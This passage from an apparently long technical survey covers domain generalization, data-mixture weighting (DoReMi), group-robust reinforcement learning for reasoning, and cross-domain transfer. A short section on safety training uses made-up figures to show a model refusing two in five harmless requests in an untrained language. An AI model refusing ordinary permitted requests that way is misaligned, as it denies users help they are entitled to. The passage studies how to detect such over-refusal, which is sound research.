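| DomainNet quickdraw | 12.1% | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet | 54.2% | 52.0% | 48.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3% | 31.5% | 30.7% |

Unlearning is a poor substitute here for leaving a domain out of pretraining. The unlearned model still classifies 45.5% of DomainNet's sketches correctly. On ImageNet-Sketch, a separate collection of sketches, its accuracy is only 0.8 points lower than that of the model trained on the captioned images alone. Another table in the paper puts its ImageNet-Sketch accuracy at 27.4%, which would still be a much smaller loss than on DomainNet. Unlearning seems to have partly impaired recognition of DomainNet's images rather than of sketches in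 general. The model also lost accuracy on ordinary photographs, which suggests general damage. In contrast, leaving renditions out of training cut accuracy on drawings by more than half and did not affect accuracy on photographs.

The paper calls the procedure an approximation. One could check it by unlearning renditions from the model that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained on a random sample, then comparing the result with their model trained only on natural images. If the two had similar accuracies on every test, unlearning would be a reasonable substitute for training without the domain.

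The paper also uses the unlearned model to compare fine-tuning methods. Its own method, CLIP-DCA, adds an output that represents an image's style and trains the classification output to be uncorrelated with it. CLIP-DCA averaged 52.1% over the 33 datasets, compared with 49.0% for standard fine-tuning on the same real images. But CLIP-DCA also trains on 4,096 synthetic pictures in 512 styles. If those styles include the ones used in testing, the method restores some of the coverage that unlearning was supposed to remove.

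### Fairer comparisons between training methods

Prior exposure affects smaller experiments too. DomainBed's networks usually start from weights pretrained on ImageNet with labels, so a hidden domain of photographs is not new to them. Yu tested how much this matters by comparing two ways of training on the remaining domains. One changes only the last layer and so relies heavily on the pretrained features, while the other fine-tunes the whole network. For PACS the results were:

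| Hidden domain | Last layer only | Whole network | Distance from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% | 104 |
| Art | 71.8% | 86.1% | 128 |
| Cartoons | 53.8% | 80.4% | 149 |
| Sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% | 210 |

The distance is the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features that a standard network extracts from two sets of images. For photographs, training the whole network on art, cartoons and sketches added nothing, so the high score mostly comes from ImageNet pretraining. A method that only preserved the pretrained features could score well on photographs without learning anything from the training domains. For sketches, training the whole network added 31 points.

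Yu recommends training from scratch or starting from self-supervised pretraining, which learns from images without labels. Of the benchmarks considered, only DomainNet and NICO++ are large enough for training from scratch. On Office-Home with supervised pretraining, training only the last layer gave better results than training the whole network (67.9% versus 65.5%). With MoCo-v2, a self-supervised method, training the whole network was better (57.3% versus 43.4%).

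This removes the leaked labels but not the leaked images. If MoCo-v2 learned from ImageNet's photographs, its pretraining data still included that domain. The reversal may also occur because self-supervised features are harder for a single layer to use, even when they contain the same information.

The second recommendation addresses information about the test domain leaking into the choice of hyperparameters, either openly or through narrowing the search in advance. Using more test domains reduces this leak because one set of hyperparameters is harder to fit to several hidden domains than to one. On one half of NICO++, choosing by test accuracy instead of validation accuracy gained 1.26 points with one test domain, 0.84 with two and 0.72 with three. On the other half, the gain fell from 0.49 to 0.10, so the leak shrank on both halves but didn't disappear on either.

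Yu then compared ten training methods under the old protocol and the new one:

| Method | Supervised ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | MoCo-v3 transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.6 | 65.7 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 67.6 | 64.9 | 71.3 |
| CORAL | 70.9 | 67.8 | 71.9 |
| Fishr | 70.2 | 65.4 | 71.8 |
| RSC | 69.0 | 67.9 | 72.0 |
| SWAD | 72.9 | 69.0 | 73.8 |

Fishr fell from third place to eighth with MoCo-v2, and RSC rose from seventh to second. SWAD, a form of weight averaging, came first every time, and group DRO stayed below ordinary training. The changes in the middle of the ranking mean less than they seem to, because only 0.2 points separate second place from sixth with the transformer.

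The main argument for the new protocol is that its rankings agree better with rankings from networks trained from scratch. The rank correlations were 0.58 and 0.60 for the two self-supervised versions and 0.26 for the old protocol. With only ten methods, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.3, so the advantage is plausible but far from certain.

### Missing facts and missing skills

Removing a domain from a language model's training text can take away both the model's knowledge of facts in that domain and its ability to read and reason about them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) studies data filtering as a safeguard for open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download. The filtering targets dual-use biology, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful applications. The study includes a prompt for turning a scientific document into a multiple-choice exam on technical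 knowledge likely to be unique to that document. A model that has not read the document may fail such an exam because it lacks the facts, however well it reasons, so failing would not show that its reading or reasoning skills stop working in biology.

To separate the two, an experimenter could ask questions with and without the necessary background in the prompt:

| What the filtered model lacks | Score without the background | Score with the background |
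|---|---|---|
| Facts only | low | high |
| Skills as well | low | low |

A high score in the last column would mean that the model had learned the relevant skills from other subjects. The score would count as adaptation rather than zero-shot transfer, as any score does when the prompt includes target data.

Training a language model only on text from before a certain year raises the same issue. A model trained on text up to 1950 lacks the information to name the winner of a 1960 election, so asking it to do so would not test its ability to generalize. A better test would be to give it the rules of a game invented in 1960 and ask for a legal move. The experimenters would also need to check the dates of their texts, since a reprint of an old book may have a modern introduction.

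Sketches mostly test skill. The CLIP model trained without renditions had photographs and names of many of the objects in its training data, but it often failed to recognize drawings of them. The wormsnake is closer to a test of knowledge, because a model trained on few pictures with that name has little basis for connecting the two. Hospital D could present either problem. If it treats a disease that never occurred at A, B or C, the developers need labeled cases of that disease, but if only the scanner is new, scans from similar machines elsewhere may be enough.

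## Language models: weighting domains and transferring between them

Developers of a language model must decide how much of each kind of text to train it on. The Pile, a public collection of 800 gigabytes of text, has 22 domains, including web pages, scientific papers and subtitles, and the default share of each comes from rules of thumb. Developers can instead train models on many mixtures and compare them on practical tasks, but this may take thousands of training runs and can fit the mixture too closely to those tasks. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) proposed a method that needs less computation. It uses group DRO and two small models, and it doesn't require practical tasks.

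### How DoReMi chooses a mixture

The method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way on the existing mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO. The domains are the groups, and each domain's score is its excess loss, the amount by which the proxy's loss exceeds the reference model's.
3. Average the domain weights over the whole of step 2, and train the large model in the ordinary way on text sampled in those proportions.

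The reference model's loss stands in for the lowest achievable loss, so excess loss is a rough form of regret. Xie and colleagues compute it token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) and count negative differences as zero. If a batch contains $N_i$ tokens from domain $i$, the domain's score is

$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{N_i} \sum_{j} \max\{\ell_{\theta,j} - \ell_{\text{ref},j},\; 0\},$$

where $\ell_{\theta,j}$ and $\ell_{\text{ref},j}$ are the losses of the proxy and the reference model on token $j$. This score takes the place of the loss in group DRO's usual weight update.

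The group DRO algorithm needs non-negative losses, but replacing negative differences with zero means a domain can gain weight just because the two models have high losses on different tokens. Suppose the proxy's loss is 0.4 higher than the reference model's on one token and 0.6 lower on another. The proxy's loss is lower on average, but the score is 0.2, the average of 0.4 and 0.

On The Pile, Xie and colleagues used a reference model and a proxy with 280 million parameters each. The resulting shares were very different from the defaults:

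| Domain | Default share | DoReMi share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Pile-CC) | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| Wikipedia in English | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Philosophy papers | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Medical papers (PubMed Central) | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| Scientific preprints (ArXiv) | 10.5% | 0.4% |

The researchers then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on each mixture. With DoReMi's shares, average accuracy on five language tasks was 6.5 points higher than with the default shares, and the model reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one.

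DoReMi lowered perplexity in all 22 domains, even scientific preprints, whose share of the training mixture it had cut by a factor of about 29. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable text needs few examples and very unpredictable text offers little to learn, so a model loses little when it sees less of either. More training on the text in between may then help in every domain. Since every domain improved, the default mixture was inefficient, and the experiment therefore can't show how well DoReMi protects one domain when doing so makes another worse.

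The proxy itself turned out to be a poor model. The table gives the logarithm of perplexity on the worst domain, where lower is better:

| Training | 280 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, default mixture | 2.39 | 1.94 |
| Group DRO (the proxy) | 2.33 | 2.11 |
| Ordinary, DoReMi's mixture | 2.19 | 1.92 |

At the larger size, the model trained with group DRO did worse on its worst domain than the one trained normally. Xie and colleagues suspect this is because the proxy model reweights losses while the final model resamples text. In these experiments, group DRO was more useful for choosing data than for training the model.

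The chosen shares also depend on the proxy model. A proxy with a billion parameters gave the largest increase to a different collection of web pages, OpenWebText. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on that mixture still beat one trained on the default mixture in every domain, so quite different mixtures can improve on the default. On another dataset, GLaM, one round of DoReMi starting from equal shares did not improve accuracy on practical tasks. A second round, with a reference model trained on the first round's mixture, matched the accuracy achieved with shares that other developers had tuned on those tasks.

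### Replications and rival methods

Later comparisons found less consistent gains from automatic mixing. *Aioli* (2024) reports experiments with small models on six combinations of sources from SlimPajama, another public text collection. The existing methods did worse than a simple fixed sampling rule on at least one combination, by up to 6.9 points of perplexity. Aioli's own method, which can adjust the shares during training, beat the fixed rule on all six, by an average of only 0.27 points.

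*DataFlex* (2026) compares DoReMi, the natural proportions and ODM on SlimPajama. ODM adjusts the shares during training by trial and error. DoReMi had the lowest perplexity with both a Qwen and a Llama model trained on 6 billion tokens. ODM came first on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and DoReMi second. However, DoReMi's Llama model scored only 25.6%, and guessing among the four options gives 25%, so the MMLU ranking means little.

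According to *DataFlex*, DoReMi favors domains with plenty of text, while ODM gives more weight to minority domains such as books and scientific preprints. Although DoReMi is a worst-group method, it weights a domain by how much worse the proxy model performs there than the reference model, so a small domain gets no extra weight if the proxy performs as well as the reference.

Methods from 2025 and 2026 often predict good mixtures from trial runs. RegMix, as *CausalMix* (2026) describes it, trains many small models on different mixtures, fits a regression that predicts performance from each domain's share, and trains the large model on the mixture with the best predicted performance. Other methods fit a formula for the loss instead. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) treats choosing a mixture as an experimental design problem, in which developers vary the shares and measure validation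 loss or task performance. Developers could still apply a worst-group rule by choosing the mixture with the lowest predicted loss on its worst domain, if they have validation text from every domain they care about.

Very different mixtures can also score almost the same. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports an average task score of 48.50% for its own method, ByDoRe, which gave Wikipedia a 31% share, and 48.22% for RegMix, which gave it 2%. The paper presents ByDoRe as the only method that correctly identified Wikipedia as a main source of knowledge, but a difference of 0.28 points is weak evidence that the larger share was right. ByDoRe's advantage in computation is clearer, since the paper estimates that DoReMi needed over 87 times as much.

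Small trials can be misleading when a domain has little text. Suppose a language has 1 billion tokens and gets 5% of the mixture. A trial on 10 billion tokens uses half of the language's text once. A full run on 1 trillion tokens needs 50 billion tokens from the language, so the model reads the text 50 times. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) argues that mixture experiments fail to scale because of such differences. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that the best number of repetitions rises with the length of training and falls as more text becomes available. The pattern held for German, French, Swahili and mathematical text, so developers would need to allow for repetition when they set the share of any small domain.

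The list of domains also changes while a model is in development. *Olmix* (2026) proposes keeping the ratios among the old domains wherever possible. If web pages, books and code make up 60%, 20% and 20% of the training data, and the developers add mathematics, they only need to find the share for mathematics. If that share is 10%, the others become 54%, 18% and 18%. Over five such updates, this approach performed as well as recomputing every share and used 74% less computation. The approach assumes that the new domain does not change the best ratios among the old ones.

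### Levels of difficulty as groups

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the better answers more likely. In a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), each answer $j$ has an advantage

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_j$ is its reward (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. If one of four answers is right, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the advantages are zero and the problem teaches the model almost nothing.

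Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, added group DRO to this procedure. They group problems by difficulty rather than by domain. They have the model try each problem eight times, record whether any attempt succeeded, and average the problem's recent records. Problems with an average below 0.1 go into one group, those from 0.1 to 0.2 into the next, and so on. A problem changes groups as the model improves, whereas a scan from hospital C stays in the same group throughout training.

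Panaganti and colleagues tested two methods separately. Prompt-GDRO keeps a running average of the loss in each group and multiplies that group's advantages by a factor that rises exponentially with the average. Rollout-GDRO changes the number of answers the model writes for each problem, keeping the overall average at four. If $v_b$ measures how noisy the training signal is in group $b$, the best number of answers is proportional to $\sqrt{v_b}$. For example, if half the problems have a noise level of 1 and half have 9, the model should write two answers to each problem in the first half and six in the second. By their approximation, this lowers the total noise by 20%.

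The loss in Prompt-GDRO combines GRPO's objective with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so it is not an error rate. The advantages for a problem add up to zero, so until an update changes the model, the average loss on that problem consists only of the penalty. High weights therefore don't necessarily go to the problems the model fails most often. Later in training, high weights went mainly to problems where at least one of eight attempts succeeded 60% to 90% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the model solves such a problem on about 11% to 25% of single attempts. A strict worst-group rule based on error rates would favor problems the model never solves, which give GRPO almost nothing to learn from.

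Panaganti and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on about 14,100 mathematics problems. In the table, "pass@8" is the percentage of test problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, scored by average accuracy.

| Parameters | Measure | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | pass@8 | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
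| | GPQA | 26.4 | 29.3 | 27.7 |
| 4 billion | pass@8 | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| | GPQA | 35.5 | 40.9 | 38.5 |
| 8 billion | pass@8 | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |
| | GPQA | 42.3 | 43.8 | 43.3 |

The paper's headline gains of 10.6% and 10.1% are relative improvements in pass@8. In percentage points, the gains range from 4.9 to 7.4. Panaganti and colleagues report each run at its best checkpoint, which can make a method with fluctuating scores look better than it is. The GPQA scores, the best evidence here of benefits outside mathematics, rose in every case, but mostly by less than 3 points.

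In a small experiment on a mathematics dataset, accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a version of group DRO that used class-based groups, and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. All the groups were within mathematics, so the results don't show that group DRO protects a neglected subject.

### Parts of an answer as groups

A worst case can also apply within a single answer. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, cut each answer into at most eight spans, with the cuts at tokens to which the model had given a probability below 5%. They expect such tokens to mark transitions between reasoning steps. Training then puts more weight on the spans with higher losses. One version minimizes

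$$\bar{L} + \sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(L)},$$

where $\bar{L}$ is the average span loss and $\rho$ is 0.1. Four spans with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 have an average of 0.3 but a robust loss of about 0.41. If every span had a loss of 0.3, the robust loss would also be 0.3.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on 10,000 mathematics examples and compared both of their versions with RTO, the non-robust method they build on:

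| Test | RTO | Variance version | KL version |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 73.2 | 78.7 | 77.3 |
| The same problems in Spanish | 66.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Competition mathematics | 18.0 | 22.4 | 18.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 26.3 | 27.3 | 26.3 |

The variance version of robust training improved accuracy most on school arithmetic, the test closest to the training data. Accuracy on the Spanish versions of these problems rose much less, so the gap between the original and Spanish scores widened from 7.2 points to 11.9. Each score comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

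On one coding test, the robust versions scored 69.0% and 70.2%, compared with 60.6% for RTO. But ordinary fine-tuning on example solutions scored 69.4%, so most of that gain only brought the score back to the level of ordinary fine-tuning.

These methods share a mathematical idea but protect different things:

| Method | Groups | What the weights change |
|---|---|---|
| DoReMi | sources of text | each source's share of pretraining |
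| Prompt-GDRO | levels of difficulty | how strongly each problem affects training |
| Rollout-GDRO | levels of difficulty | the number of answers per problem |
| Span-level training | parts of an answer | how strongly each part affects training |

### Training on one kind of reasoning

To measure transfer between subjects, researchers can train a model on one subject with reinforcement learning and test it on others. Pretraining data usually covers those other subjects, so they are absent only from the reinforcement learning.

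*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) begins by comparing 18 published models before and after reinforcement learning on public data. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 points in the domains they were trained on and fell by an average of 3.19 points in others. One model gained 30.12 points in its own domain and lost 23.31 elsewhere. If the averages count all models equally, this model accounts for more than half of the average gain and about two fifths of the average loss.

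The published models also differed in their training methods and data, so Hu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one in mathematics, one in programming and one in subjects that need more background knowledge. Training on mathematics helped with programming and vice versa, but neither helped much with law, finance or medicine. Training on the knowledge-based subjects carried over to mathematics and programming better than to other knowledge-based subjects. The pattern held with a different training algorithm, longer training and another starting model.

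*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared six domains, with 3,000 training examples from each. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when they were trained on another domain. They improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (predicting what a piece of code will do without running it) only when they were trained on the same domain. The results were similar for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

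Two other studies trained models on mathematics. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested them on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, and *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) on mathematics, programming and puzzles. The main results are:

| Study | Trained on | Other tests that improved | Little gain, or a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | mathematics or programming | the other of the two | law, finance, medicine |
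| Hu and colleagues | knowledge-based subjects | mathematics, programming | other knowledge-based subjects |
| Cheng and colleagues | one of six domains | mathematics, programming, science | logic, simulation, tables |
| *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* | mathematics | new mathematics tests | programming and science (slight gains), logic puzzles (a loss in larger models) |
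| *Can One Domain Help Others?* | mathematics | puzzles | programming (a loss) |

The studies disagree about puzzles and programming. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, the puzzle average rose from 9.07% to 24.08% after training on one mathematics dataset and to 21.13% after training on another. The model may have started so low partly because it did not give its answers in the required form, which reinforcement learning on any subject could correct. Cheng and colleagues tried to rule out this effect by training until accuracy stopped rising and by repeating the experiment with the larger model, which follows instructions better. Their finding that logic needs its own training data is therefore probably better evidence on whether the reasoning itself transfers.

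Cheng and colleagues attribute this pattern to pretraining. They argue that models have read a great deal of mathematics, programming and science, and that reinforcement learning on almost anything makes that knowledge easier to use, while less familiar domains require new skills. With only six domains, it is hard to separate this from the simpler explanation that similar subjects help each other. However, shared subject matter was evidently not enough for simulation, whose problems consist of code, because training on other domains, including programming, did not help with it.

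New tasks within a familiar subject are easier. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that a model trained on some algebra tasks gained 11.7 points on algebra tasks left out of training, and the corresponding gain for arithmetic was 6.3 points.

Cheng and colleagues also found that removing problems of unsuitable difficulty improved results within a domain but reduced transfer to others. Methods like Prompt-GDRO, which concentrate training on a narrow band of difficulty, could reduce transfer in the same way. The GPQA gains are some evidence against this, but a test on logic puzzles or law would be more informative. In October 2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) still described the extent of transfer as actively debated. It compares training on 48,000 mathematics problems with training on the same problems plus 5,000 in programming, which could show how much a small amount of data from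 a second domain adds.

### Training on several domains at once

If logic puzzles need their own training data, developers can add some. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Guru-7B and Guru-32B, on about 92,000 examples from all six domains. On 17 tasks from those domains, Guru-7B beat the best comparable open model by 7.9% and Guru-32B by 6.7%. Many earlier open models were trained only on mathematics and programming, so the gains may come mainly from training on the tested domains.

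The Guru models therefore provide evidence about domains in the training data, not about unseen ones. Some of those domains are small. After filtering, simulation has about 3,700 examples, or 4% of the total, while mathematics has about 54,400. A worst-group rule could give simulation more weight.

Researchers could test whether variety itself helps by training on five of the domains, testing on the sixth, and comparing the result with training on the same number of examples from one domain. Cheng and colleagues' smaller mixture does not show whether it does, because it contained all six domains and had 18,000 examples, six times as many as each single-domain set.

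### Safety training and missing languages

Safety training can have the same gaps. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests using examples in some languages and on some subjects, but users may write in other languages or ask about other subjects. *When Benchmarks Lie* reports that its classifier for malicious prompts did worse on datasets left out of training. This shows that such losses can occur, although those datasets came from different sources, which is a different kind of gap from a missing language.

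A held-out-language test of refusal training would need harmless requests as well as harmful ones. These made-up results show why:

| Language | In the safety training? | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | no | 70% | 5% |
| 3 | no | 95% | 40% |

In language 3, the model refuses two in five harmless requests, so it may be reacting to the unfamiliar language. Testing only harmful requests would miss this, and the training would seem to have transferred perfectly. Training the same model with safety examples in languages 2 and 3 would show how much of each failure comes from the missing data.

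Many developers also train models on human preferences. A reviewer compares two answers, and training makes the preferred one more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this without a separate reward model. If $a^1$ is the preferred answer to prompt $x$ and $a^2$ the other, the loss on the pair is

$$\ell(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(a^1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^2 \mid x)}{\pi_0(a^2 \mid x)}\right),$$

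where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model before preference training, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability.

Ramesh and colleagues proposed group-robust preference optimization in 2024. As Jin and colleagues describe it, the method maximizes performance on the worst group when group labels are available. Applying it to DPO means using the worst-group objective with the loss above. The groups could be languages, subjects or communities of users.

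At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_0$, so the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, for every pair in every language. A language with few comparisons then gains weight if its loss falls more slowly than the others'.

Disagreement among reviewers can distort these weights, as noisy labels do in other uses of group DRO. If 95% of reviewers prefer the same answer in one language and only 80% do in another, the lowest achievable average losses are about 0.20 and 0.50, so the second language could keep most of the weight. Subtracting a reference model's loss, as DoReMi does, would reduce this problem. With or without this change, the method does not cover a language with no comparisons.

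Sahu and Wells (2026) introduce DRO-REBEL in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*. The method trains for the worst distribution within a chosen distance of the preference data and does not require named groups. They report that it outperforms earlier robust and non-robust methods on unseen mixtures of preferences in three sets of experiments. One set tests a model on a dialogue dataset from outside its training domain.

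Whether such a method can protect an unseen language depends on how it measures distance. Suppose 2% of the training prompts are in Swahili. A population with 20% Swahili prompts, but otherwise the same, has a KL divergence of about 0.30 from the training data, so a large enough limit would include it. If the training data contain no Swahili, the divergence is infinite for any population that uses it, so no finite limit includes that population. The chi-squared distance, another of Sahu and Wells' options, has the same restriction. Yet their illustration of the problem shows users whose preferences lie entirely outside the region the training data cover.

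Their third option, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far examples would have to move to turn one distribution into another. It can include prompts that never occurred in training if they are close to prompts that did. If an English request and its Swahili translation count as close, training on the English request could also protect performance on the Swahili one. But the developers would need a distance measure that places the two requests close together, and they would probably have to take it from a model already trained on some Swahili.
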